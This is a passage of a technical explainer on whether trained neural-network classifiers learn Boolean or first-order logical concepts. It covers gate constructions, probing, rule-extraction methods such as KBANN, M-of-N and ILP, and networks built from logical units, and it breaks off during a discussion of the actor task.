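# Do Neural Networks Trained on Classification Learn Boolean or First-Order Logical Concepts?

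## What it would mean for a unit to compute a logical concept

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "bus" and "not bus". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the sorting rule by adjusting many numbers until the program's answers mostly agree with a set of labelled examples. Since the 1940s, researchers have compared parts of such networks with the operations of logic. If one part of a trained network stood for "A and not B", and another for "every green point is also red", a person could restate at least some of the network's rule in words and check it. Testing whether trained networks contain such parts requires experiments, but first we need some definitions and a little arithmetic.

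### Units and gates

Neural networks are built from units. In the standard account, given in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function.

activity = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + bias)

With weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5 and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87. The unit's output then depends on f. A step function returns 1 for any total above zero and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, here 0.70. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns positive totals unchanged and 0 for negative ones, so it gives 0.87.

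Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activities of the previous layer as input. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. For these networks, "unit" will mean one channel, which is one such set of weights together with the map of activities it produces.

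Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent then repeatedly measures the network's error on labelled examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Hidden units are corrected only through their effect on the final answer, so the procedure doesn't specify what a hidden unit should represent.

Let a and b be features that take the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, and consider a unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1). The sum inside the ReLU is −1 when both features are absent, 0 when one is present, and 1 when both are present. The unit therefore outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, which is AND. For k features, a unit that adds them with a bias of −(k − 1) computes the AND of all k. ReLU(1 − a) computes "not a", and ReLU(a − b) computes "a and not b".

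OR needs only a different threshold from AND. A step unit with weights 1 and 1 computes AND when its bias is −1 and OR when its bias is 0, because it then fires whenever at least one feature is present. A ReLU unit is slightly harder to use, because ReLU(a + b) gives 2 when both features are present. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) gets an output of 0 or 1 with two layers. The first computes ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 only when neither feature is present, and the second negates it.

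All of this assumes that inputs are exactly 0 or 1. With a = 2 and b = 0, the AND unit returns 1, although B is absent. With a = b = 0.7, it returns 0.4, which is neither true nor false. Most activities inside a trained network are graded, so whether a unit is an AND gate depends on the values its inputs take as well as on its weights.

### XOR and the hidden layer

A single unit cannot compute some simple concepts, such as exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is present. Suppose a step unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias c computed XOR. It must stay off when both features are absent, so c ≤ 0. It must fire for either feature alone, so w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + c > −c ≥ 0. But w₁ + w₂ + c is the total when both features are present, so the unit would fire when it should stay off. Geometrically, a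 unit separates its inputs with a straight line, and no straight line puts two opposite corners of the square of possible inputs on one side and the other two on the other. Minsky and Papert proved this in 1969.

One hidden layer is enough to get round it. Jurafsky and Martin work through a network with two hidden ReLU units:

| a | b | h₁ = ReLU(a + b) | h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1) | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
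| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer gives the two "exactly one" cases the same pair of activities, (1, 0), so a straight line can separate them from the other cases.

Other networks also compute XOR. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a set of lecture notes by Grosse, uses step units for "at least one" and "both", and an output that fires when the first is on and the second is off. Bates joins "not both" and "at least one" with an AND. A network could also add ReLU(a − b) to ReLU(b − a), so that its hidden units stand for "A without B" and "B without A". These networks give the same answers on all four inputs but use different intermediate concepts, so nobody could tell from the answers which concepts a given XOR network contains.

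### Any circuit can be built, and why that settles little

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, began the comparison with logic. They modelled a nerve cell as a device that either fires or does not, according to a fixed threshold, and treated each firing as the assertion of a proposition about what had excited the cell. They proved that in a network without loops, a propositional formula with time delays describes when each cell fires. They also proved that some network realises each such formula, except those that are true when all the inputs are false. These are excluded because a cell with a positive threshold cannot fire when nothing excites it. The bias of a modern unit removes that restriction. For example, ReLU(1 − a) outputs 1 when a is 0.

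*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves the equivalent for ReLU networks. Its procedure turns any Boolean circuit (any wiring of AND, OR and NOT gates) into a network that computes the same function, in time polynomial in the circuit's size. The procedure replaces each gate with units like those above, adds units that pass a value along unchanged so that every wire runs between neighbouring layers, and gives a weight of 0 to each connection that the circuit lacks.

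Grosse shows that a single hidden layer can compute any Boolean function if it has one unit for every possible input pattern, so depth is not necessary. With inputs coded as +1 and −1, a step unit with weights (−1, 1, −1) and a bias of −2.5 fires only for the pattern (−1, 1, −1), and the output layer maps each hidden unit to the right answer for its pattern. For 20 features this takes 2²⁰ hidden units, a little over a million. Grosse comments that this kind of universality is not very interesting, because it amounts to the ability to memorise the training set.

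This is also why these theorems don't settle whether trained networks learn logical concepts. They prove that suitable weights exist by constructing them from a known formula. Gradient descent is guided only by the network's errors, and a lookup table may make as few errors as a simple circuit of logic gates.

High accuracy on held-out examples does not by itself show that a network's units compute a logical concept. Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with hidden layers of 200 and 100 units to distinguish assignments that satisfy a formula from those that do not. On one set of benchmark formulas, some with hundreds of thousands of variables, the networks made no errors on held-out examples. This result measures the networks' outputs, not what their units compute. The unsatisfying assignments were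 also generated by random coin flips, so a network might distinguish them from satisfying ones by a much cruder property than the formula.

Bates builds networks by hand, so the purpose of every weight is known, but warns that this is not true of networks trained by gradient descent, whose units may be permuted, rescaled and entangled. Entanglement is the most serious of these obstacles, because a computation spread over many units may leave no single unit that computes the concept. An AND unit still computes AND if it changes places with its neighbour, or if it outputs 3 instead of 1 and the next layer divides by 3. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a fixed network can imitate one that learns, but they likewise cautioned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

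### Boolean and first-order concepts

So far every concept has been Boolean, which means it is a condition built from true-or-false features with AND, OR and NOT, such as "has wheels and has no wings". A first-order concept describes objects, their properties and the relations between them, and it can use "for all" and "there exists". For example, "every green point is also red" is first-order, because it means "for all x, if x is green, then x is red".

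The difference looks large and can vanish in practice. Take a display with three positions, each of which can carry a green mark, a red mark, both or neither. Write G₁ for "position 1 is green", R₁ for "position 1 is red", and so on. Then "every green point is also red" is true of exactly the same displays as

(not G₁ or R₁) and (not G₂ or R₂) and (not G₃ or R₃).

A small ReLU network can compute this concept for three positions. For each position i, a hidden unit vᵢ = ReLU(Gᵢ − Rᵢ) detects a violation, which occurs when Gᵢ is 1 and Rᵢ is 0. The output ReLU(1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃) is 1 when there are no violations. The same construction works for three hundred positions, with three hundred violation units. Over a fixed, finite set of positions, "for all" is a long AND and "there exists" is a long OR. Relations make the formula longer, but it is still built from ANDs and ORs. For example, "every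 green point has a red point to its left" requires, for each position, an OR over the positions to its left. McCulloch and Pitts used quantifiers this way, as an abbreviation for "long but finite disjunctions and conjunctions".

A network with a fixed set of inputs could therefore classify every possible display correctly and still give us no reason to credit it with more than a Boolean concept. The two readings differ when the cases change. For example, the first-order sentence applies unchanged to a display with a fourth position, but the three-part formula has no term for that position.

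They can also differ within the original display. Suppose that no training example has a green mark at position 3. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input on that connection, and here the input is always 0, so the weights on G₃ stay at their random starting values. The network can classify every training example correctly and still respond arbitrarily to a green mark at position 3. Evidence for a first-order concept must therefore show transfer to objects, numbers of objects or arrangements absent from training.

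Even transfer needs careful interpretation. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so much of its transfer to new positions comes from its architecture. Loops have a similar effect. McCulloch and Pitts describe a cell that excites itself, so it keeps firing once a condition p has held. This wiring lets a single cell realise "there was a time when p" for a past of any length. In a network with separate weights for every position, the same transfer would be better evidence about the effect of training. Since every test is finite, some sufficiently long Boolean formula will always fit the results. Testing a wider range of new cases makes such a formula a less plausible account of the network, but never rules it out.

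### Implementing, matching and using

"This network has a unit for A and B" can mean different things. It may mean only that the network *can implement* the concept, so some setting of its weights would compute it. It may mean that a unit *matches* the concept, so its activity is high on roughly the inputs where the concept is true. Or it may mean that the network *uses* the unit as the concept, so changing the unit changes later computation as a change in the concept's truth value should.

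A unit can match a logical concept perfectly without the network using it. Suppose a network with two hidden units has to pick out things with wheels. Its inputs a and b are 1 when A ("has wheels") and B ("has windows") are true, and 0 otherwise. The hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(a) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output score is 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂. The network can implement "A and B", because h₂ computes it, and h₂ matches "A and B" on all four possible inputs. But setting h₂ to 0, 1 or 50 does not change the score, because its outgoing weight is zero. Such a unit can also exist without training, since some units in a wide layer with random starting weights will match simple concepts by chance.

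Matching also depends on the choice of inputs. If every wheeled thing in the data has windows, then h₁, which responds to wheels alone, matches "A and B" as well as h₂ does. Only a picture of something with wheels and no windows, such as a bicycle, would distinguish the two.

A non-zero outgoing weight does not show that the network uses a unit either. Suppose h₂ also has a weight of 1, and the network answers "wheels" whenever h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.5. Setting h₂ to 0 never changes the answer, because h₁ is active whenever h₂ is. But setting h₂ to 1 on a picture without wheels does change the answer. Anyone who claims that the network uses a unit therefore has to predict which change should have which effect. Interchange interventions, which copy an activation from one input's run into another's, can test such predictions.

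### What a probe can show

Researchers often look for a concept in a whole layer at once by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's activations whether the concept is true of the input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is in effect one extra unit attached from outside. Because it uses a weighted combination of activations, it can predict the concept even when no single unit in the layer matches it.

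A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the network uses it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, later layers may never use the information the probe detects. The wheels network illustrates this, since a probe on its hidden layer would detect "A and B" without error. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction between availability and causal use as well established.

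Another problem with probing for logical concepts is that the probe may compute the concept itself. Suppose a layer has one unit for A, another for B and none for their conjunction. A linear probe can still learn to add the two activities and apply a threshold, and it will then detect "A and B" perfectly although the network never computed it. XOR is a better test because no linear probe can compute it from separate units for A and B, so if the probe succeeds, the layer must already have done part of the computation. But a wide enough layer of ReLU units with random weights will usually make XOR readable too, so Barez and colleagues advise comparing the result with probes on random representations. They also recommend the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, in which the same probe has to learn randomly assigned labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the concept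 minus its accuracy on the random labels. If a probe scores 95% on the concept and 90% on random labels, its high accuracy on the concept mostly reflects its capacity to memorise.

*Representation in large language models* (2025), however, compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If somebody else can follow the clues, I may not be able to, but if a child can, surely I can too. Similarly, if a suitably weak probe can decode a feature, the network could in principle use it as well. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes, but it doesn't show that the network does use the feature. The same work discusses an objection from Levinstein and Herrmann that a probe may have detected a different feature that was correlated with the intended one in the training data.

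A probe's failure is also inconclusive. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take a low score to mean that the property is missing from the representation, and Barez and colleagues list this as a misuse of probing. A linear probe on separate units for A and B fails at XOR, even though those units contain all the information needed to compute it with one more layer.

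To test whether a network uses a concept that is present in its activity, an experimenter has to change that activity. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example from the board game Othello. An experimenter who has used probing to find the activity pattern for "black tile on e4" can replace it with the pattern for "white tile on e4" and see whether the network's later output fits the altered board.

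## Extracting logical rules from trained networks

Translating a network's weights into readable rules is an older approach than probing or editing its activations. Researchers in neural-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with formal logic, took it up around 1990, when a typical network had one hidden layer and a few dozen units. Their motive was mostly practical, since a doctor who would never trust a table of weights might check a list of if-then rules. To produce such a list, they had to decide which logical condition each hidden unit represented and how much of the unit's behaviour that condition left out.

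### From rules to weights and back

Tran and d'Avila Garcez, in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, count KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) among the earliest of these systems. Towell and Shavlik designed it to start from rules written by an expert. For the rule "A if B and C and not D", KBANN creates a unit for A, gives the links from B and C a weight of 4 and the link from D a weight of −4, and sets the bias to −6. The total is 2 when the conditions hold and −2 or less when they don't. Rules that feed into other rules become hidden layers, so each hidden unit initially represents a named concept from the rules. Gradient descent then corrects the weights using examples, and the last step extracts the corrected rules from the network.

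Extracting rules from a trained network is harder than inserting them, because training leaves the weights uneven. Fu's subset search looks for sets of conditions that make a unit's weighted sum plus bias positive whatever the other inputs are. Consider a sigmoid unit with inputs a, b and c, weights 2.2, 1.8 and −2, and a bias of −1. The search returns three rules for this unit, "a and b", "a and not c", and "b and not c". The first qualifies because the total is still 1 when c is present. No single condition is enough. For example, a alone gives −0.8 when c is present and b is absent.

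The method becomes unmanageable with more inputs. Each input may have to be present, may have to be absent, or may not matter, so a unit with 20 inputs has 3²⁰ candidate rules, about 3.5 billion. The list of correct rules can also be long. If any 10 of the 20 inputs are enough to activate the unit, the list contains 184,756 rules.

Towell and Shavlik's remedy was the M-of-N rule, which is true when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Their procedure groups links of similar weight, gives every link in a group the group's average, drops groups too weak to affect the result, readjusts the bias and then counts. In the example the three weights have an average size of 2. Since "not c" is 1 − c, the total becomes

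2(a + b + (1 − c)) − 3,

which is positive exactly when at least two of the three conditions hold. The single rule "2 of {a, b, not c}" replaces the three that subset search found.

Towell and Shavlik reported in 1993 that the M-of-N rules they extracted from trained KBANN networks were nearly as accurate as the networks themselves. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) therefore seem to go too far when they write, in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, that nobody could re-extract KBANN's knowledge after training because it had become distributed over the network. But KBANN networks began as logical rules, so finding rules in them afterwards is weak evidence about networks that begin with random weights. When Craven and Shavlik applied the M-of-N method to ordinary networks, they changed the training procedure to push the weights into groups.

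### Rounding a unit to the nearest Boolean function

Tsukimoto (2000) treated extraction as a problem of approximation. A unit with three binary inputs has eight possible outputs, and a Boolean function of the same inputs is a column of eight zeros and ones. The nearest Boolean function is the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the unit's outputs. Each row contributes its own term to that sum, so we can find the nearest function by rounding each output separately. For the unit above this gives:

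| a | b | c | total | output | rounded | error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.2 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 |

The rounded column is "(a and b) or (a and not c) or (b and not c)", the same rule as before. Tsukimoto's method doesn't have to list all the rows. It adds a conjunction to the formula if the unit's output stays at 0.5 or more when the remaining inputs take their least favourable values. Restricting the test to short conjunctions keeps the work polynomial in the number of inputs.

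Rounding changes the hidden unit's output by 0.21 on average, and the effect on the network's answer depends on the next layer. Suppose an output unit produces "yes" only when the hidden unit's activity exceeds 0.8. The network then outputs "yes" for one input, the row with a and b present and c absent. With the rounded unit, it would output "yes" for four. A rule that correctly predicts which side of 0.5 the hidden unit falls on in every row therefore gets the network's answer wrong in three of the eight rows. At the output unit's threshold of 0.8, the hidden unit computes "a and b and not c". If training had made all the weights and the bias five times larger, every hidden-unit output would lie within 0.02 of 0 or 1, and rounding would not change the network's answer.

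D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) wanted to guarantee that extraction is sound, meaning that every extracted rule is true of the network. They used an ordering of the input patterns. In a single unit, replacing each negatively weighted input by its negation makes every weight positive, so making more conditions true can only raise the output. If one input pattern activates the unit, every pattern above it in the ordering does too, so the search can skip those patterns. This can fail in a whole network, because an input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. In that case, they divide the network into parts where the ordering holds and combine the rules in a way that preserves soundness. Their proof that the method also finds all the rules covers only networks that don't need to be divided.

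Other methods don't use the weights. Methods that derive rules from a network's parameters are usually called *decompositional*, and those that derive them from its behaviour are called *pedagogical* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020, *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*). A pedagogical method might feed the network many inputs, record its outputs and fit a decision tree to the results. It works on any classifier, but can't show what the hidden units compute. It would extract the same rule from all the XOR networks in the previous section, even though their hidden units differed.

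### Layer by layer through a deep network

Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested whether M-of-N rules could describe the units of deep convolutional networks. For each hidden unit, their program picks the cut-off between "active" and "inactive" that gives the most information about the network's output. It then picks cut-offs for the unit's inputs in a similar way, ranks the inputs by weight size, and tries every rule of the form "M of the first N". For n inputs, the ranking reduces an exponential search to roughly n² rules, but it may miss the best rule when inputs are correlated.

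The program scores each rule by its error plus a penalty for complexity. The error is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, or one minus the rule's *fidelity*. Complexity is the number of conditions in the rule when it is written as an OR of ANDs, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. "2 of {a, b, not c}" expands into three pairs, or six conditions. This is the most that any M-of-N rule on three inputs can have, so its complexity is 1. "a and b and not c" has three conditions and a complexity of 0.61, and a rule with a single condition has a complexity of 0.

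For one first-layer unit in a network that classified pictures of clothing, the most accurate rule was a 5-of-13 rule. A mild penalty on complexity reduced it to a 3-of-4 rule. A heavy penalty reduced it to a rule with a single input, which had about five times the error of the 5-of-13 rule.

The main experiments used three networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer. The first used ReLU units in its convolutional layers, and the second used tanh, a function that flattens out at both ends like the sigmoid. The third learned its hidden layers by reconstructing the images before it was trained to classify them. The researchers gave the rules for each layer the real activations of the layer below, so that errors couldn't build up. A chain of rules running from pixels to answer would therefore do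 worse than the reported figures.

The hidden layers were mostly hard to describe accurately with simple rules. In the second layer of the tanh network, rules with an average complexity of 0.18 were wrong 6.6% of the time, and simplifying them to 0.048 raised the error to 8.4%. The 128-unit layer was much harder to describe in both the ReLU and the tanh network, and allowing longer rules did not remove the error. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that this layer has many inputs that are individually too weak to include in a rule but together have a large effect on the total.

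The output layer looked much better. These are the results for three convolutional networks trained on different datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy, no penalty | Complexity | Accuracy, mild penalty | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| MNIST digits | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

These percentages somewhat overstate how much the rules capture. MNIST has ten digits, so if an output unit counts as active when the network chooses its digit, a rule that always predicts "inactive" is right about 90% of the time. The Olivetti set has 40 people, so the same rule would score about 97.5%. The extracted rules still do clearly better than that. In the network that had first learned to reconstruct images, however, no rule of any complexity described the output layer accurately.

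To test whether the M-of-N search was too weak, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared it on small networks with CORELS, a program that finds provably optimal rule lists. For the first hidden layer of a network that rated cars, CORELS reached 93.4% accuracy and the M-of-N search 90.3%, with similar complexity. On the second layer both exceeded 98%. The faster M-of-N search therefore lost little accuracy where the two could be compared, but CORELS ran out of memory on a network with just 25 hidden units, and nobody knows what an optimal search would find in larger ones. They leave open whether the method or the networks are at fault. Five years later, in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) still described progress as limited, even on plain fully connected networks.

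### First-order rules from activations

The rules so far combine the states of individual units and don't mention objects. One early way to include objects was to translate first-order statements into true-or-false features before they reached the network, so the network still learned Boolean concepts. Tran and d'Avila Garcez describe a system called CILP++ that does this.

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, derived first-order rules from the activations of an image classifier. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a family of methods that search for rules covering as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. The rules can contain variables, as in "F is a face if F contains some part A and A is a nose".

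Their test images were collages of faces in which the eyes, nose and mouth were either in their proper places or shuffled. They trained three standard convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, to tell the two kinds apart, and all three exceeded 99% accuracy. They then trained small detectors to predict from a network's activations where the eyes, nose and mouth are. For some concepts, the region the detector marked and the intended region shared only 23% of their combined area, partly because the activation maps are coarse. A separate program used the centre of each detected part to work out which parts were above or to the left of which others. Finally, Aleph, an ILP system, was given these facts for 100 images, including those nearest the network's decision boundary, and searched for a rule.

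For VGG16, Aleph learned the rule that an image is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose. The rule gave the same answer as the network on 99.60% of 1,998 images. This agreement, called fidelity, was 99.05% for AlexNet, whose rule also required one part to be to the left of another, and 99.75% for ResNeXt-50.

These are first-order rules, but it's unclear how much of their first-order content comes from the network. The detectors show that the network's activations carry information about where a nose is. But Rabold and colleagues wrote the geometric formula for "above", and Aleph supplied the variables. The parts also appear in only a few positions, so "the nose is in the middle and the mouth is at the bottom" picks out the same images without using any relation between objects. The rules would have the same fidelity to a network that had learned only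 this Boolean condition.

Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, induced whole theories in a similar way. Fulde (2023) describes the experiments in a review with the same title. Ferreira's team trained three convolutional networks on drawings of trains, each to recognise one type of train, with about 99% accuracy. Type A, for example, covers "war trains", which have a reinforced car and a passenger car, and "empty trains", in which every wagon is empty. For each of 11 such concepts, the team trained a linear probe (a "mapping network" with no hidden layer) on 800 labelled images. They kept the concepts that the probes predicted with at least 90% accuracy, and an induction program then searched for the shortest definition of each type using those concepts.

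For two of the three networks, the induced theory was logically equivalent to the dataset's own definition, and for the third it was slightly narrower. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* (Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), a talk on this line of work, reports average fidelity of 98.7% to 99.7%. With lower-level concepts such as "has a long wagon", it was 94.6% to 98.2%.

The talk also describes a search for the smallest set of activations from which a mapping network could still predict a concept. In the network trained on type A, 2 of 10,480 activations were enough to recognise an empty train with 99.4% accuracy, and 4 were enough for a war train. This network had been trained only on labels for type A, not on labels for either concept. Other concepts were spread across far more activations. Predicting "has a freight wagon" in the second network took 2,374.

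"Every wagon is empty" is a first-order condition, and a linear combination of two activations matches it almost perfectly. But the drawings contain few wagons, so a Boolean condition would fit equally well, and the team didn't report testing longer trains than those in training. The induction step was also Boolean. Fulde explains that the program treated even "has a long wagon" as a single true-or-false feature, so the quantifiers were inside the labels people had supplied.

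The choice of vocabulary limits any method of this kind. Concept induction, for instance, fits logical class expressions to the inputs that activate a hidden unit. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) points out that earlier work identified the objects a unit responds to, but not the visual properties that activate it. A unit labelled "tractor or barn" may actually be responding to large red surfaces.

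### Why high fidelity is weak evidence

A fidelity of 99% does not prove that the network follows the extracted rule, because any accurate rule will agree closely with an accurate network. Suppose that on a two-class task the network is right on a share p of the inputs and a rule is right on a share q. They can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they agree on at least p + q − 1 of the inputs. A perfect definition of the task will therefore agree with a 99% accurate network on at least 99% of inputs, whatever the network does internally. Most of the fidelity in the face and train experiments could have arisen this way. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that their chosen concepts may not correspond to the features the network relies on.

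To test this problem directly, Ferreira and colleagues added four traffic signals to the train drawings, two at the top and two at the bottom, and trained 50 networks to say whether any signal was on. A top signal was on exactly when a bottom one was, so a network could solve the task using either pair. Given the dataset's labels, the induction program produced the same theory for every network, "bottom left or bottom right is on". Given the mapping networks' readings of the activations, it produced theories that differed between networks. The theory mentioned only the top pair for 22% of the networks and only the bottom pair for 42%.

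On these images, the bottom-signal rule has equal fidelity to a network that uses only the top pair and one that uses only the bottom pair. The theories built from activations are better evidence, because a network that doesn't use a signal is less likely to keep information about it, but they still have the limits of any probe. Testing a particular network with a top signal on and both bottom signals off, a combination the dataset never contains, would settle the question for that network.

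Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 digit images so that the MNIST network misclassified every one. When they replaced its output layer with their most complex extracted rules, the resulting model classified 376 of the images correctly. They suggest that the rules may be more robust than the network. The result also means that the rules and the network disagreed on at least 376 of the altered images, although they had agreed on more than 99% of ordinary ones.

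Fidelity is more useful for ruling explanations out. When Ferreira and colleagues gave the induction program five concepts chosen at random, fidelity dropped sharply, as it should if the vocabulary is inadequate. High fidelity may also be all that a user needs. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie extract rules from a medical classifier and build a second network with those rules fixed in place. A hospital that used the second network would know which rules the network was following, even if the first had worked quite differently.

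### Networks built from logical units

Another option is to skip extraction and build the network out of logic in the first place. Perreault and colleagues do this with Neural Logic Networks, whose units can only be ANDs or ORs. In an AND unit, each input has a weight A between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the input is a necessary condition. If c is the probability that the condition holds, the input contributes the factor

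1 − A(1 − c),

and, leaving aside a term for unobserved data, the unit multiplies these factors together. An input with A = 0 contributes 1 and so has no effect. An input with A = 1 contributes c, which makes the product zero if the condition is false. Negative weights stand for negated conditions.

After training on final tic-tac-toe boards labeled "× has won" or "× has not won", such a network recovered the rules of the game exactly. Perreault and colleagues compare it with an earlier system, the Rule-based Representation Learner, which also has AND and OR units in its hidden layers but ends in an ordinary layer of weighted sums. On the same boards, its hidden units learned a distributed representation instead of the winning lines, and the last layer combined their outputs. Logical units were therefore not enough to produce readable rules; it also mattered that the final layer could not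 freely mix them.

In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) learn the logic before building the network. Given part of a truth table, their algorithm looks for the few input bits that most often change the answer when flipped. A standard program for simplifying circuits then finds a short formula in those bits. The algorithm repeats this on the remaining errors, joins the formulas with XOR, and compiles the finished circuit into a ReLU network, gate by gate. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove which small groups of units compute which gates, but they don't claim that every unit has a meaning of its own. The compiled networks did better than conventionally trained networks of the same size in several settings where data were sparse, and worse in others.

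These results don't show that ordinary training finds logic. A unit in a Neural Logic Network can only be an AND or an OR, and in Ghoukasian and Kratsios's networks gradient descent never chose the gates. Like the hand-built circuits of the previous section, these systems show what a network can implement, but they also show that an algorithm can find the circuit from examples. A more informative experiment would give a network logical units but allow training to leave them unused.

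*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) builds logical operations into a language model, which is in effect a classifier that picks the next word or word fragment. It replaces a quarter of each feed-forward layer with units that compute two sigmoid values, A and B, from the same input and output A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). Training can still turn such a unit into an ordinary one-feature unit by shrinking the weights behind B to zero, which holds B at 0.5 and makes both outputs half of A.

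Most units moved in that direction, with 221 of the 257 active units in the first layer making almost no use of B. Fewer than ten units in the whole 12-layer model passed a strict test for two-operand logic, nearly all of them in the first layer. One of these separated common function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". The logic also faded during training, with the average value of A × B in the first layer falling from 0.195 to 0.087 over two passes through the text. When Oskin made the feed-forward layers entirely logical, training broke down after about 16,000 steps.

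Oskin also tried a first-order unit, which can represent "some earlier word had property M". The unit's value is the larger of M's value at the current word and the unit's own previous value multiplied by a learned decay rate. At a rate of 1 the value never decays, so the unit is a true "there exists" over everything read so far. Oskin started the rates near 0.99, and training lowered all of them, until the typical unit's value halved in about one and a half words. The resulting units were useful and often readable. For example, one fired on a comparative and helped to predict "than". But the units represented something closer to "one of the last few words had property M" than to a quantifier over the whole text.

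In the language model, the AND units mostly became something else, but many of the same kind of unit learned to do logic on a different task. Oskin trained small networks on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. Products of features suit this task far better than sums. Over 15 runs, the share of units doing real two-operand logic was 0.6% just before the networks began to solve the task and 47.5% when they began to solve it. Gradient descent can evidently produce logical units when the architecture supplies them and they help with the task.

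## Small networks in which units come to state propositions

Oskin's parity networks had logical operations built into their units. Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021), in *Logical Information Cells I*, used only ordinary units and looked for logic that emerged during training. Most of their hidden layers had between 25 and 55 units, few enough to plot every unit's activity over the whole range of inputs and sort the units by hand. In the first of their two tasks, the actor task, a network works out who or what is making a movement, which calls for propositional logic. In the second, the coloured-bar task, it judges how two bars overlap, and the answers are naturally defined using "for all" and "there exists".

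### The actor task

The actor task comes from neuroscience. Neromyliotis and Moschovakis (2017), in *Response Properties of Motor Equivalence Neurons of the Primate Premotor Cortex*, recorded single neurons in two macaques that were moving their eyes, a hand or both towards a target. They studied 55 neurons that fired before eye movements and before hand movements. About half of these had the same preferred direction for the eye and the hand, so their firing depended much more on where the movement would go than on which body part (the actor) would make it. But a network with 50 hidden units, trained on the activity of all 55 neurons together, identified the actor almost without error.

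Belfiore and colleagues replaced the recorded neurons with 55 simulated ones. For a movement at angle θ, each has the activity

exp(κ cos(θ − μ)) / (2π I₀(κ)).

This is a bell curve wrapped around a circle. It peaks at the unit's preferred angle, μ, which can differ between the three possible actors: the eye (E), the hand (H), and the eye and hand together (EH). The number κ sets how narrow the bell is, and I₀(κ) keeps the area under it equal to 1. The network receives only the 55 activities and must output the actor and the angle. Two output units encode the actor as a corner of an equilateral triangle, and two more give the cosine and sine of the angle.

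Every later unit has no bias and computes tanh(4 × weighted sum), so its activity lies between −1 and 1. Belfiore and colleagues chose the factor of 4 partly to make activities more nearly discrete. For example, a weighted sum of 0.5 gives an activity of 0.96, compared with 0.46 without the factor.

### From a constant sign to an implication

To find out what a hidden unit had learned, Belfiore and colleagues plotted its activity against the angle for each of the three actors. In the network with one hidden layer, 35 of the 50 units showed the same pattern. Two of the three curves were almost constant, near +1 or −1, while the third crossed zero twice.

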